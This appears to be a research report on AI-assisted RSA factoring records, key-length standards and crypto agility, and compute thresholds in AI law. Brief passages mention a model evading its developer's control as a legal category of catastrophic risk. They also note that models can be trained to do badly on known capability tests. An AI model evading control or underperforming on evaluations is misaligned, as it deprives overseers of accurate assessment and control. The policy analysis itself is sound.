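The team that factored RSA-240 also factored RSA-250. According to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), the computation ran on tens of thousands of machines around the world and took a few months. The ten extra digits multiplied the work by 2.8, almost exactly what the formula for the number field sieve gives. The record then stood for six and a half years.

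Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on September 3, 2026. He used the number field sieve, in a heavily optimised version of CADO-NFS, and ran the most demanding stages on GPUs. Devin, Cognition's AI coding agent, helped to write and optimise the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the runs. Lu published a technical account on September 9, which *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, by kjfriedo, summarises for the Czech news site Root.cz. At first he had posted little more than one of the two factors and a joke about paper and pencil. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* mistakenly reported that he had seemingly used no AI and presumed that he had tried primes at random.

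The main computation took about two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu valued at about $414,000. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should need roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250. That would be about 8,000 core-years on 2020 processors, so each of Lu's GPUs did the work of about 600 processor cores. Newer chips and better code both contributed. Lu estimated that his sieving was about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known work before it.

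The new record lasted 16 days. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) announced that he had factored the 896-bit number on September 19 with Claude, the AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis had Claude adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. It ran on idle GPUs, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Lu factored RSA-270 in November, but that number is 895 bits long, one bit short of the record, according to the record list at *Is RSA broken?* (2026).

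These results count as engineering because the underlying method did not change. kjfriedo reports that Lu himself insisted he had found no new mathematical attack, and Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) attributes the September 270-digit result to coordinated computing capacity. The published figures fit this account: RSA-896 took about 2.2 times as many GPU-years as RSA-260, and the number field sieve formula gives a factor of 2.6. This is only a rough check because the two teams may have used different GPUs, but a better algorithm for large numbers should have moved the ratio further from the formula's.

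GPUs had also been used before. In 2014, *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* described moving one part of the number field sieve to a GPU, and a single consumer card could keep up with between three and ten quad-core processors. Moving the rest of a record-sized computation was a large programming job. AI agents probably made that job quicker, which may be why two people at AI companies finished it within weeks of each other. Neither record shows how long the job would have taken without the agents.

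Engineering gains and new algorithms affect long keys very differently. Cook estimated that a 2048-bit key would take roughly 10^10 times as much work to break as RSA-260. An engineering gain that cuts the work tenfold removes one of those ten factors of ten, and it saves the same proportion on a short key as on a long one. A new algorithm whose work grows more slowly with key length would save the most on the longest keys, as the number field sieve did.

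AI systems have also begun to improve the attacks themselves. In November 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that agents working with cryptographers had found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys, an obsolete length that some older systems still use. Keys of 2048 bits and longer remained secure.

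## How do key-length standards allow for better algorithms?

Cryptographers now choose key lengths with explicit formulas that include one allowance for faster computers and another for better methods of attack. The allowance for better methods has more than covered the published progress in factoring, but it would not help against a method that breaks long keys almost as easily as short ones. Standards bodies therefore also set expiry dates for key lengths and press organisations to build systems that make it possible to replace one algorithm with another.

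### Lenstra and Verheul's model

Twenty years after RSA's designers recommended 200 digits, advice on key sizes was plentiful but not much better explained than theirs. In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Lenstra and Verheul (2001) complained that it was often hard to tell what the recommendations were based on, "other than marketability". They published a formula in which every assumption is a number that the reader can change. Lenstra, at Citibank, and Verheul, at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, wrote for designers who wanted a cautious estimate for the next 20 to 30 years.

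The formula starts from an amount of computing that is safely beyond an attacker's means. Lenstra and Verheul did not want to base this amount on published factoring records, because they assumed that unpublished work was many years ahead. They tell a story about Mike Wiener, who in 1993 designed a $1 million machine that could find a Data Encryption Standard (DES) key in 3.5 hours. After he presented the design at a conference, someone offered him, for 15% less, a similar machine that was already five years old.

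The formula starts from the DES, a cipher the US government introduced in 1977 with a 56-bit key. Nobody had published a much faster way to break it than trying the keys one by one, which takes about 500,000 MIPS-years. Users of the formula choose the last year in which they were willing to trust the DES. The default is 1982, which in effect assumes that 500,000 MIPS-years was out of reach that year for anyone attacking an ordinary business.

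To project the figure into later years, Lenstra and Verheul assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. They also assumed that cryptanalysts, who study how to break ciphers, halve the work of attacking a given RSA key every 18 months, so algorithms improve at the same rate as hardware.

Lenstra and Verheul based their rate of algorithmic improvement on the previous 25 years, for which they listed fifteen developments in factoring and related methods. They also checked the rate against older records. Their formula starts from the 512-bit modulus that researchers factored in 1999, but starting from the first 100-digit factorization in 1988, or from RSA-129 in 1994, gives nearly the same key sizes, so the rate described past progress fairly well.

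### A key for 2020

Lenstra and Verheul give the example of a company that has to protect information for 20 years, until 2020. The amount of computing that is out of an attacker's reach in year y is:

500,000 × 2^((y − 1982)/1.5) × 2^((y − 1982)/10) MIPS-years

The first power of two allows for faster hardware and the second for larger budgets. From 1982 to 2020, hardware improves by a factor of about 42 million and budgets grow by a factor of about 14. The result is 2.94 × 10^14 MIPS-years.

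The allowance for algorithms runs only from 1999, because the 512-bit record already reflects the methods of that year. The next 21 years contain 14 periods of 18 months, so an attacker in 2020 should need 2^14, or 16,384, times less work than an attacker in 1999 for the same modulus. To be safe in 2020, a modulus must require 16,384 × 2.94 × 10^14, or about 4.8 × 10^18, MIPS-years with the methods of 1999. The 512-bit modulus took at most 10,000 MIPS-years, so the new one has to be 4.8 × 10^14 times as hard to factor. The shortest modulus that meets this requirement has 1,881 bits, according to the running-time formula for the number field sieve.

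Adding the allowances one at a time gives a rough idea of what each contributes to the length.

| Allowance added | Factor | Key length so far |
|---|---|---|
| None (500,000 MIPS-years, 1999 methods) | | about 620 bits |
| Faster hardware, 1982–2020 | 42 million | about 1,260 bits |
| Larger budgets, 1982–2020 | 14 | about 1,380 bits |
| Better algorithms, 1999–2020 | 16,384 | 1,881 bits |

The allowance for better algorithms adds about 500 bits, more than a quarter of the key. It is smaller than the hardware allowance mainly because it covers 21 years instead of 38.

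The required key length also depends on the starting point, which is a matter of judgement. A key meant to last until 2005 needs 1,149 bits with the default setting, but only 879 if a company was willing to trust the DES until 1995. Lenstra and Verheul agreed that figures like 1,881 look more exact than they are, but they left the rounding to their readers. This was partly because they did not want to encourage the common but mistaken belief that the length of an RSA key has to be a multiple of 32, 64 or 128.

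### How the forecasts compare with the record

Researchers factored RSA-768 in December 2009, so we can check the assumed rate of progress over its first ten years. The 512-bit modulus factored in 1999 had taken at most 20 years of computing on a 450 MHz PC. By the number field sieve formula, a 768-bit modulus is about 6,000 times harder, so it would have taken roughly 120,000 years on the same PC with the same methods. *Factorization of a 768-bit RSA modulus* (Kleinjung, Aoki and colleagues, 2010) puts the actual effort at almost 2,000 years on one 2.2 GHz processor core.

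That is a reduction by a factor of about 60. The higher clock speed accounts for a factor of five, which leaves a factor of about 12 for everything else, including better algorithms, better software and processors that do more per cycle. Lenstra and Verheul had allowed a factor of about 100 for better algorithms alone.

This check is crude. The RSA-768 team did about twice as much sieving as it needed, to make a later stage easier, so the true gain was probably somewhat larger than 12. But the formula exaggerates how much harder it is to factor a much longer modulus, so part of the apparent gain may not be real. Neither correction brings the figure close to 100. Progress in algorithms seems to have slowed soon after Lenstra and Verheul extrapolated it.

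They erred on the safe side, as they intended. They wanted lower bounds for safe key lengths and generally chose assumptions that made attacks look easier than they were. Someone who followed their advice got a key longer than necessary, at least against published attacks.

Kleinjung and colleagues, including Lenstra, also forecast when a 1024-bit modulus might be factored. Going from 512 bits to 768 had taken a decade, and the larger problem was several thousand times harder. Factoring a 1024-bit modulus would be only about a thousand times harder than factoring a 768-bit one, so they thought it "not unreasonable" to expect an academic team to do it well within the next decade. They advised users to phase out 1024-bit keys within three to four years.

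At the end of the paper they were more careful, calling the ten-year forecast optimistic. They were confident that no open academic effort like theirs would factor a 1024-bit modulus within five years unless "something dramatic" happened, but wrote that "all bets are off" after that.

Kleinjung and colleagues were right in their five-year forecast but wrong in their ten-year one. The factoring record was 829 bits in February 2020 and is 896 bits in December 2026. By the number field sieve formula, factoring RSA-896 takes about 40 times as much work as factoring RSA-768. They had expected a thousandfold advance in much less time.

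The forecast missed because computers and methods together improved far less than it required, not for lack of effort. It assumed a project about the size of the RSA-768 factorization, and the team that factored RSA-250 in 2020 used somewhat more computing time than that, about 2,700 core-years. But by the same formula, each core-year achieved only four or five times as much in 2020 as in 2009.

Predictions about factoring have therefore been wrong in both directions. Rivest's average forecast for 2020 was too low, while Odlyzko's projections and the RSA-768 team's were too high. A user who relied on the RSA-768 team's projections replaced some keys earlier than necessary, but one who relied on Rivest's average might have kept using a key after others could break it.

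### Key lengths with expiry dates

A standards body can approve a key length for a limited period and set a deadline for users to move to something stronger, even if it does not know when keys of that length will fail. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this through the cryptographic standards it sets for federal agencies.

The NIST white paper *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen et al., 2025) describes how the minimum key length for RSA has changed. NIST first approved RSA for digital signatures in 2000, with a minimum of 1024 bits. In 2013 it raised the minimum to 2048 bits because factoring methods had improved and computing power had increased.

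NIST states these requirements as security strengths. A strength of 80 bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^80 operations, and a 1024-bit RSA key was supposed to provide at least that strength. A 2048-bit key provides 112 bits and a 3072-bit key roughly 128. This common scale lets NIST set one requirement for many algorithms and adjust an algorithm's key length when attacks on that algorithm improve.

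NIST has projected since 2005 that users would have to move to 128 bits of strength by 2031, which for RSA would have meant 3072-bit keys. Because of the threat from quantum computers, it now wants users to go directly to post-quantum algorithms instead, which are designed to resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. It still intends to disallow 112-bit public-key algorithms, including RSA with 2048-bit keys, in 2031.

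Responsible users stop relying on a system well before it might become vulnerable, so an expiry date is not a prediction that someone will break the key on that day. Lenstra and Verheul make the same point about their own table, in which 1024 bits is enough until 2002. They write that this does not mean such keys are safe only until then.

The dates also depend on who sets them. Lenstra and Verheul's table calls for 2054 bits by 2023 and 2493 by 2030, which would have ended the use of 2048-bit keys about eight years before NIST plans to. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) collects the advice of several agencies. NIST accepts 2048 bits for 2019 to 2030, and the French agency ANSSI accepts the same length for 2021 to 2030, while the German agency BSI asks for 3000 bits for 2023 to 2026. All three agencies had access to the same published research on factoring.

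### Steady gains and jumps

A margin works best when attacks improve gradually. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, produced two such improvements against 1024-bit RSA. One was the method mentioned earlier, which factors keys with less computation. The other, Kovacs reports, reduces the computation needed to forge a signature.

Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (roughly, "Four billion queries for one forgery: AI tests the limits of RSA"), reports that DeepMind cut computing costs by a factor of 3.5. It is unclear which of the two results this describes, but even if it is factoring, Lenstra and Verheul's formula allows for a gain of that size in less than three years. The result is another good reason to retire 1024-bit keys, which NIST stopped accepting for new signatures long ago, but a 2048-bit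 key has enough security margin to absorb it.

The forgery result poses a different kind of problem for a key-length formula. Lenstra and Verheul had to assume that breaking RSA is as hard as factoring the modulus, which nobody has proved. A formula based on factoring is therefore little guide to attacks that avoid factoring.

Some advances are also too large for any reasonable margin to cover. Lenstra and Verheul warned that "a single bright idea" could make a popular system much weaker or even useless. This had already happened to the knapsack cryptosystems, a family of public-key systems that a new type of attack broke in the 1980s. Lenstra and Verheul limited their formula to systems for which they thought such a breakthrough unlikely.

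Lenstra and Verheul had particular trouble with elliptic-curve cryptography, a type of public-key cryptography with much shorter keys than RSA. Attacks on well-chosen curves had hardly improved in twenty years, so they had no trend to extrapolate. They suggested two key lengths for 2020, 161 bits for users who expected no progress and 188 bits for users who preferred to assume that attacks would improve as fast as factoring. But they feared that a real advance against elliptic curves would be fatal even with the extra 27 bits.

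For ciphers such as DES, in which both parties share one secret key, they made no allowance for better algorithms. They assumed that if someone found an attack faster than trying every key, users would switch to another cipher. Their model therefore already relied on replacing ciphers where a margin made little sense.

A recent example is HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. In July 2026, CyberScoop reported, Anthropic's Claude and a human researcher found a mathematical shortcut that halved HAWK's effective key strength. Doubling the key size could in principle have restored the lost security, but it would have removed much of what made the scheme attractive. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to Ivezic. Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, so no user had to change anything.

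Quantum computers would bring a much larger jump in attacks on RSA. On an ordinary computer, doubling the length of a modulus makes factoring enormously harder. With Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for factoring, the work grows roughly as the cube of the length, so doubling the length multiplies it by only about eight. The user's encryption time can grow by the same factor. Longer keys then lose the advantage that made RSA practical, because each extra bit increases the user's work by about the same proportion as the attacker's.

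Lenstra and Verheul left quantum computers out of their formula because it was unclear in 2001 whether anyone could build them. No existing machine comes close to breaking a 2048-bit key, but estimates of how many qubits this would take have fallen quickly. Google estimated in 2019 that it would take 20 million qubits and eight hours, and in 2025 that it would take under a million qubits and less than a week.

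A longer RSA key might compensate for one improvement of this size, but it would slow RSA considerably and would not provide a lasting margin. NIST has responded by replacing RSA.

### Crypto agility

Planned replacement depends on crypto agility, the ability to replace an algorithm or key length without rebuilding the system around it. Barker and colleagues stress that the replacement must preserve both security and "ongoing operations", so that a bank, for example, can change a cipher without shutting down its payment system.

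When two computers open a secure connection, they first agree on algorithms that both support. An agile protocol lets designers add new algorithms and remove weak ones while keeping old and new machines able to communicate. Within a program, agility means that developers can change the algorithm without rewriting all the code that uses it.

Hardware is harder to change because many devices have a fixed RSA key length. If the minimum rises during a device's lifetime, its owner has to replace the device. Barker and colleagues think it is generally cheaper to design for a longer key from the start. Post-quantum algorithms can also strain equipment in ways that a longer RSA key would not. A 3072-bit RSA key produces a 384-byte signature, while ML-DSA, one of the new NIST standards, needs 2,420 bytes for roughly the same strength against ordinary computers.

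Past replacements have taken decades. In 1999, after it became practical to find a DES key by trying every possible key, the US government approved Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times, as a temporary solution. A stronger cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard, followed in 2001, but NIST did not disallow Triple DES until 2024.

SHA-1 is probably a more worrying case, because researchers had found an actual weakness in it. SHA-1 is a hash function, which reduces a message to a short fingerprint that the sender can sign. In 2005, researchers showed that it was easier than expected to find two messages with the same fingerprint. In 2006, NIST urged federal agencies to stop relying on new SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010. But many existing protocols depended on SHA-1, so NIST had to allow exceptions to keep older systems working. It now recommends moving off SHA-1 completely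 by the end of 2030, 25 years after the discovery.

These delays are also a reason to keep a generous margin. If it takes twenty years to remove an algorithm, the key has to withstand twenty years of progress after the decision to replace it. An organisation that can switch in two years needs a smaller margin.

According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that gives US government agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography. The most important systems have to move earlier, by 2030 for the algorithms that establish encryption keys and by 2031 for digital signatures.

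### The warnings of December 2026

Less than six months later, officials had reason to speed up this timetable. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the affected systems or describe the methods.

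On the same day, NSA (2026) advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. National security systems are the government's most sensitive networks, including classified and military ones. Under the accompanying guidance, operators should find and remove several encryption methods that the government has not approved for these systems. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance contains no claim that anyone has broken or weakened those methods. According to the guidance, larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3072-bit RSA, may serve as a stopgap for systems that operators cannot upgrade yet.

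This use of a longer key is more modest than the one RSA's designers had in mind, because it only gains time until a replacement is in place.

A day later, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said that there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The agency did not change its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems are due to move by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse insisted that the deadlines "aren't optional".

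This discovery is easily confused with research that Anthropic published two days before the US announcement. Anthropic's four papers concern lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new post-quantum standards. One describes a quantum attack on those standards, and the other three support the security of lattice-based systems. The attack is far from practical, because it would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Whitehouse said that the undisclosed discovery concerned other algorithms.

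On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

Lenstra and Verheul assumed that unpublished attacks were ahead of published ones, and two governments and two companies have now confirmed that some are. Outsiders cannot recalculate a safe key length from a discovery they have not seen, but they can act on the warning because NIST had already published replacement algorithms and governments had set dates for adopting them. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness should now be measured by agility rather than by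 faith in any one algorithm.

The time a warning saves depends on how quickly an organisation can respond. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people with automatically updated devices will get the rest of the improvement without doing anything. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish migrating their own systems several years from now, but they now intend to finish by the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems.

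## What are AI compute thresholds meant to do?

Governments use compute thresholds to decide which AI models need extra reporting, testing or auditing. The European Union and three American states have written such thresholds into law. None of these laws bans training a model above the threshold. A developer who stays below it avoids the duties attached to it, but may still face them if the law provides another way to identify dangerous models.

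### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models in two tiers. Providers of all such models have to document them and adopt a copyright policy. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission looks for three things when deciding whether a model is general-purpose: at least 10^23 FLOP of training compute, the ability to generate language, images or video, and competence at a wide range of tasks. A model trained with less compute can still qualify.

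The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". Under the current text (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*), a model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure.

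Heim and Koessler explain that Article 52 lets a provider contest the presumption by demonstrating that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, for example with evaluation results. If the provider succeeds, it can stop further evaluations and drop the security precautions it has already taken. The Commission can also put a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP into the upper tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. In doing so, the Commission considers factors such as the model's size, the quality of its training data and the number of its users.

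The European Commission can change the EU AI Act's compute threshold without new legislation. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements as one of the reasons. The threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the text of July 27, 2026.

The American states use a threshold ten times as high, 10^26 operations. California came first with SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and again, in amended form, in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois General Assembly passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026. The governor signed it that July despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state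 laws, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The three laws define a "frontier model" in almost the same words. The compute count includes the original training run and any later adjustment of the model through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Each law puts its heavier duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| Law | In force | Duties above 10^26 operations | Extra duties for large developers | Official advice on updates |
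|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | since January 2026 | Report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days | Published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | yearly, first due by January 1, 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | from January 1, 2027 | Report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours | As in California, plus registration with the state | yearly from 2028 |
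| Illinois SB 315 | from January 1, 2027 | Report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit; audit and framework start in 2028 | yearly from 2029 |

The safety frameworks concern catastrophic risk, which all three laws define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as one in which a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon or evades its developer's control.

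No official can change the compute threshold in any of the three states. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the Legislature can act on the advice. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but amendments removed this power, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The amended New York law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets a state office make rules and consider further reporting duties, but it does not list the threshold among the things the office may change.

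The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which is no longer in force. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls it the first living example of a compute threshold. The order required companies to tell the government about plans to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was lower, at 10^23 operations.

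The Secretary of Commerce was to update these numbers "as needed on a regular basis", so this was the easiest American threshold to update. It was also the easiest to abolish, which President Trump did by revoking the order when he took office in 2025.

### Filters and caps

All of these thresholds are filters that select models for scrutiny without deciding its outcome. Heim and Koessler want a filter to ensure that regulators learn what developers are building and that developers put enough effort into understanding the risks. They would then let evaluation results determine which safeguards a model needs. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk. The agency first checks whether a contaminant has passed a set concentration, and it studies a site more thoroughly only if it has.

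A cap forbids training runs above the threshold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an international cap based on an agreement that Barnett and other researchers proposed the year before. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Under the plan, states would also move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and verify each other's compliance. People could keep using existing models. Barnett recommends that governments prepare now so that they can still impose such limits if they later decide the limits are necessary.

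Better algorithms would undermine this cap in two ways. Developers could train a dangerous model in a monitored data centre without exceeding the limit, so governments would have to lower it. Developers could also train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor, where a lower limit would do little good because inspectors wouldn't see the violation. Barnett thinks it would probably be infeasible to govern AI through compute if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train such a model. The plan therefore restricts both training and research, including research that makes AI generally more capable.

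Erosion does more harm under a cap than under a filter. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes slightly more than 10^26 FLOP today, that the threshold is 10^26, and that better methods later cut the requirement to 10^25. Under a filter, the developer of a model with this capability would no longer have to report on it. The government would lose an early warning, but it could still investigate if it heard about the model some other way. Under a cap, developers could legally build the model that governments wanted to prevent.

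They may not be able to undo the mistake either. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Software is also easy to copy, so no state could be sure that another had deleted every copy. Governments would then have to monitor small clusters everywhere, which is much harder than monitoring a few large data centres.

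Filters also differ in how much coverage they lose as capable models come to need less training compute. In the EU, the Commission can still place a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in the upper tier. California has no such fallback, because amendments to SB 53 removed models below the compute threshold from the bill. A company that has trained only models below 10^26 operations has no duties as a frontier developer, however capable those models are. Even a company that has trained a model above the threshold need not report incidents involving its models below it, though the law encourages such reports.

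California's legislators acknowledged this gap in the findings at the start of SB 53. They wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed. Ordinary liability and criminal law still apply to these models, but mostly after the harm is done.

### Is compute a good enough proxy for risk?

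The case for compute as a filter is largely practical. Training compute is hard to cheat on because using less of it with the same training method produces a weaker model, whereas developers can train a model to do badly on a known capability test. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out, so they could verify how much computation a customer used without seeing the model or its data. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold doesn't affect most small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler put the cost of the chips for a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million in 2024.

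It also helps to have the compute figure before training starts, because nobody knows exactly what a larger model will be able to do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model whose smaller versions could hardly do any arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests are scored, since a test that gives no credit for near misses makes gradual progress look sudden. The article responds that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, such as how often a self-driving car crashes. Regulators can't use compute to predict which new ability will appear, but it gives them an idea of which models to examine.

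*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers from the AI company Cohere, summarises Sara Hooker's doubts about compute as a measure of risk. Hooker headed Cohere's research lab. The primer questions whether compute indicates capability and whether capability indicates risk. Developers can make a model more capable by removing duplicates from its training data, fine-tuning it on better examples or letting it use tools, often with little extra training compute. The risk depends on the data, the safeguards and the setting in which people use the model. The primer contrasts this with thresholds for low birth weight, where there is good evidence that the measurement is directly related to the harm.

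Two of the primer's examples are weaker evidence than they appear. The first is that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Parameter counts alone do not show how much compute each model used, because that also depends on the amount of training text. The second is that Google needed 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images in 2012, while other researchers did the same task a year later with two cores and four GPUs. This mainly reflects faster hardware, which does not change the number of operations.

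The point about improvements after the main training run is much stronger, and the other side accepts it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. They still advise regulators to count only the main run. They write that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and that developers repeat it so often that recounting each time would be a burden. The EU and the three states do count fine-tuning compute.

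Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker that a crude measure is acceptable if crossing the threshold leads only to reports and tests. Stricter requirements would need either a better measure or a higher threshold. The news site Transformer made a related argument in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, after California's governor questioned compute thresholds in the debate over an earlier bill, SB 1047. If regulators dropped compute thresholds and measured dangerous capabilities directly, they would have to test every new model. Most of those tests would find no dangerous capabilities, and many startups could not afford them.

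The tests also lack a standard method, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out, and evaluators can hardly prove that a model lacks an ability. The defenders seem to be right on this point, at least as long as crossing the threshold leads only to reports and tests. The Cohere primer does not rule out thresholds either, but it suggests supplementing or replacing compute with other measures and letting thresholds change over time.

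Both sides accept that algorithmic progress weakens a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and they regard more efficient training as ordinary progress, not as a way to evade the rules. The Institute for Law & AI's article acknowledges that new algorithms could greatly reduce the compute an advanced model needs, and calls for every threshold to come with a way to update it. Cohere acknowledges that more training compute has historically made models more capable, but doubts that compute is the main cause of their progress.

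## How fast does algorithmic progress erode a fixed compute threshold?

Better methods probably cut the training compute needed for a given AI capability by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, but the evidence for this range is poor. The best-known estimates run from 3 to 60, and a recent experiment with small models found a factor of less than 2. After three years, a threshold would be out of date by a factor of about 4 on the lowest estimate and more than 200,000 on the highest. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things, some of which matter much more for a threshold than others.

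### A simple model

Suppose that a capability takes C FLOP to train today, and that better methods divide this amount by g every year. After t years the capability takes:

C / g^t

Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. For a capability that initially requires 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, these estimates imply very different compute requirements later.

| Yearly factor (g) | Requirement halves every | After 1 year | After 3 years | Time until 10^23 FLOP is enough |
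|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 10^24 | 10^22 | 2 years |
| 60 | 2 months | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 1.1 years |

The last column uses 10^23 FLOP because the European Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose at that level. On the middle estimate, the compute needed for a given capability could fall from the EU's upper tier to the edge of the lower one within two years.

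The bottom row soon becomes hard to believe. A single A100 chip at peak speed performs 4.6 × 10^19 operations in less than two days. At g = 60, a capability that took $7 million worth of chips in 2024 would cost about $32 three years later, even if chips got no cheaper. After 14 years it would take roughly one operation. A factor of 60 may describe a single year, perhaps just after an unusually inefficient model was trained, but it makes little sense to compound it for long.

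The formula assumes that g is constant over time and the same for every capability and size of training run, and that all developers get better methods at once. It also counts only training compute, so it misses developers who reach a capability by using more compute per answer with a smaller model. None of these assumptions is quite true, but the formula is still a convenient way to see what an estimate of g implies.

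### How researchers estimate g

Anson Ho describes two ways to estimate g from existing models in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The "lines on a graph" approach is to choose a test score, find the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and measure how fast the requirement fell. The "fancy statistics" approach is to fit an equation that relates compute, capability and release date across many models. Both need training compute figures, which companies often keep secret, and tests that stay useful for years, which are rare because models soon get nearly everything right.

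The usual baseline is a statistical estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and an older collection called Penn Treebank. They started from a standard scaling law:

loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

The loss measures prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can avoid, and A, B, a and b are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that parameters and data become more effective at a steady exponential rate, so that a billion parameters in 2020 are as effective as several billion in 2015. The best-fitting rates measure algorithmic progress. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the overall rate of progress is the sum of the two rates.

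After comparing about 90 versions of the equation, Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the simple model, this makes g about 2.7, and probably between 1.8 and 6.3. People usually round it to 3. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain, but no gain in the dataset reached even 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues acknowledged this and warned against assuming that anyone could now train a tiny model to match a huge one.

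With updated data, the confidence interval has widened to between 1.5 and 64 a year, according to Ho, who led the 2024 study. He also takes seriously an objection from the researcher Parker Whitfill. The equation assumes that all laboratories are equally good at any given date, but some have better algorithms and data than others. If those laboratories also buy more compute, the equation cannot separate the two advantages. Whitfill calculated that true progress might be as much as nine times slower, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

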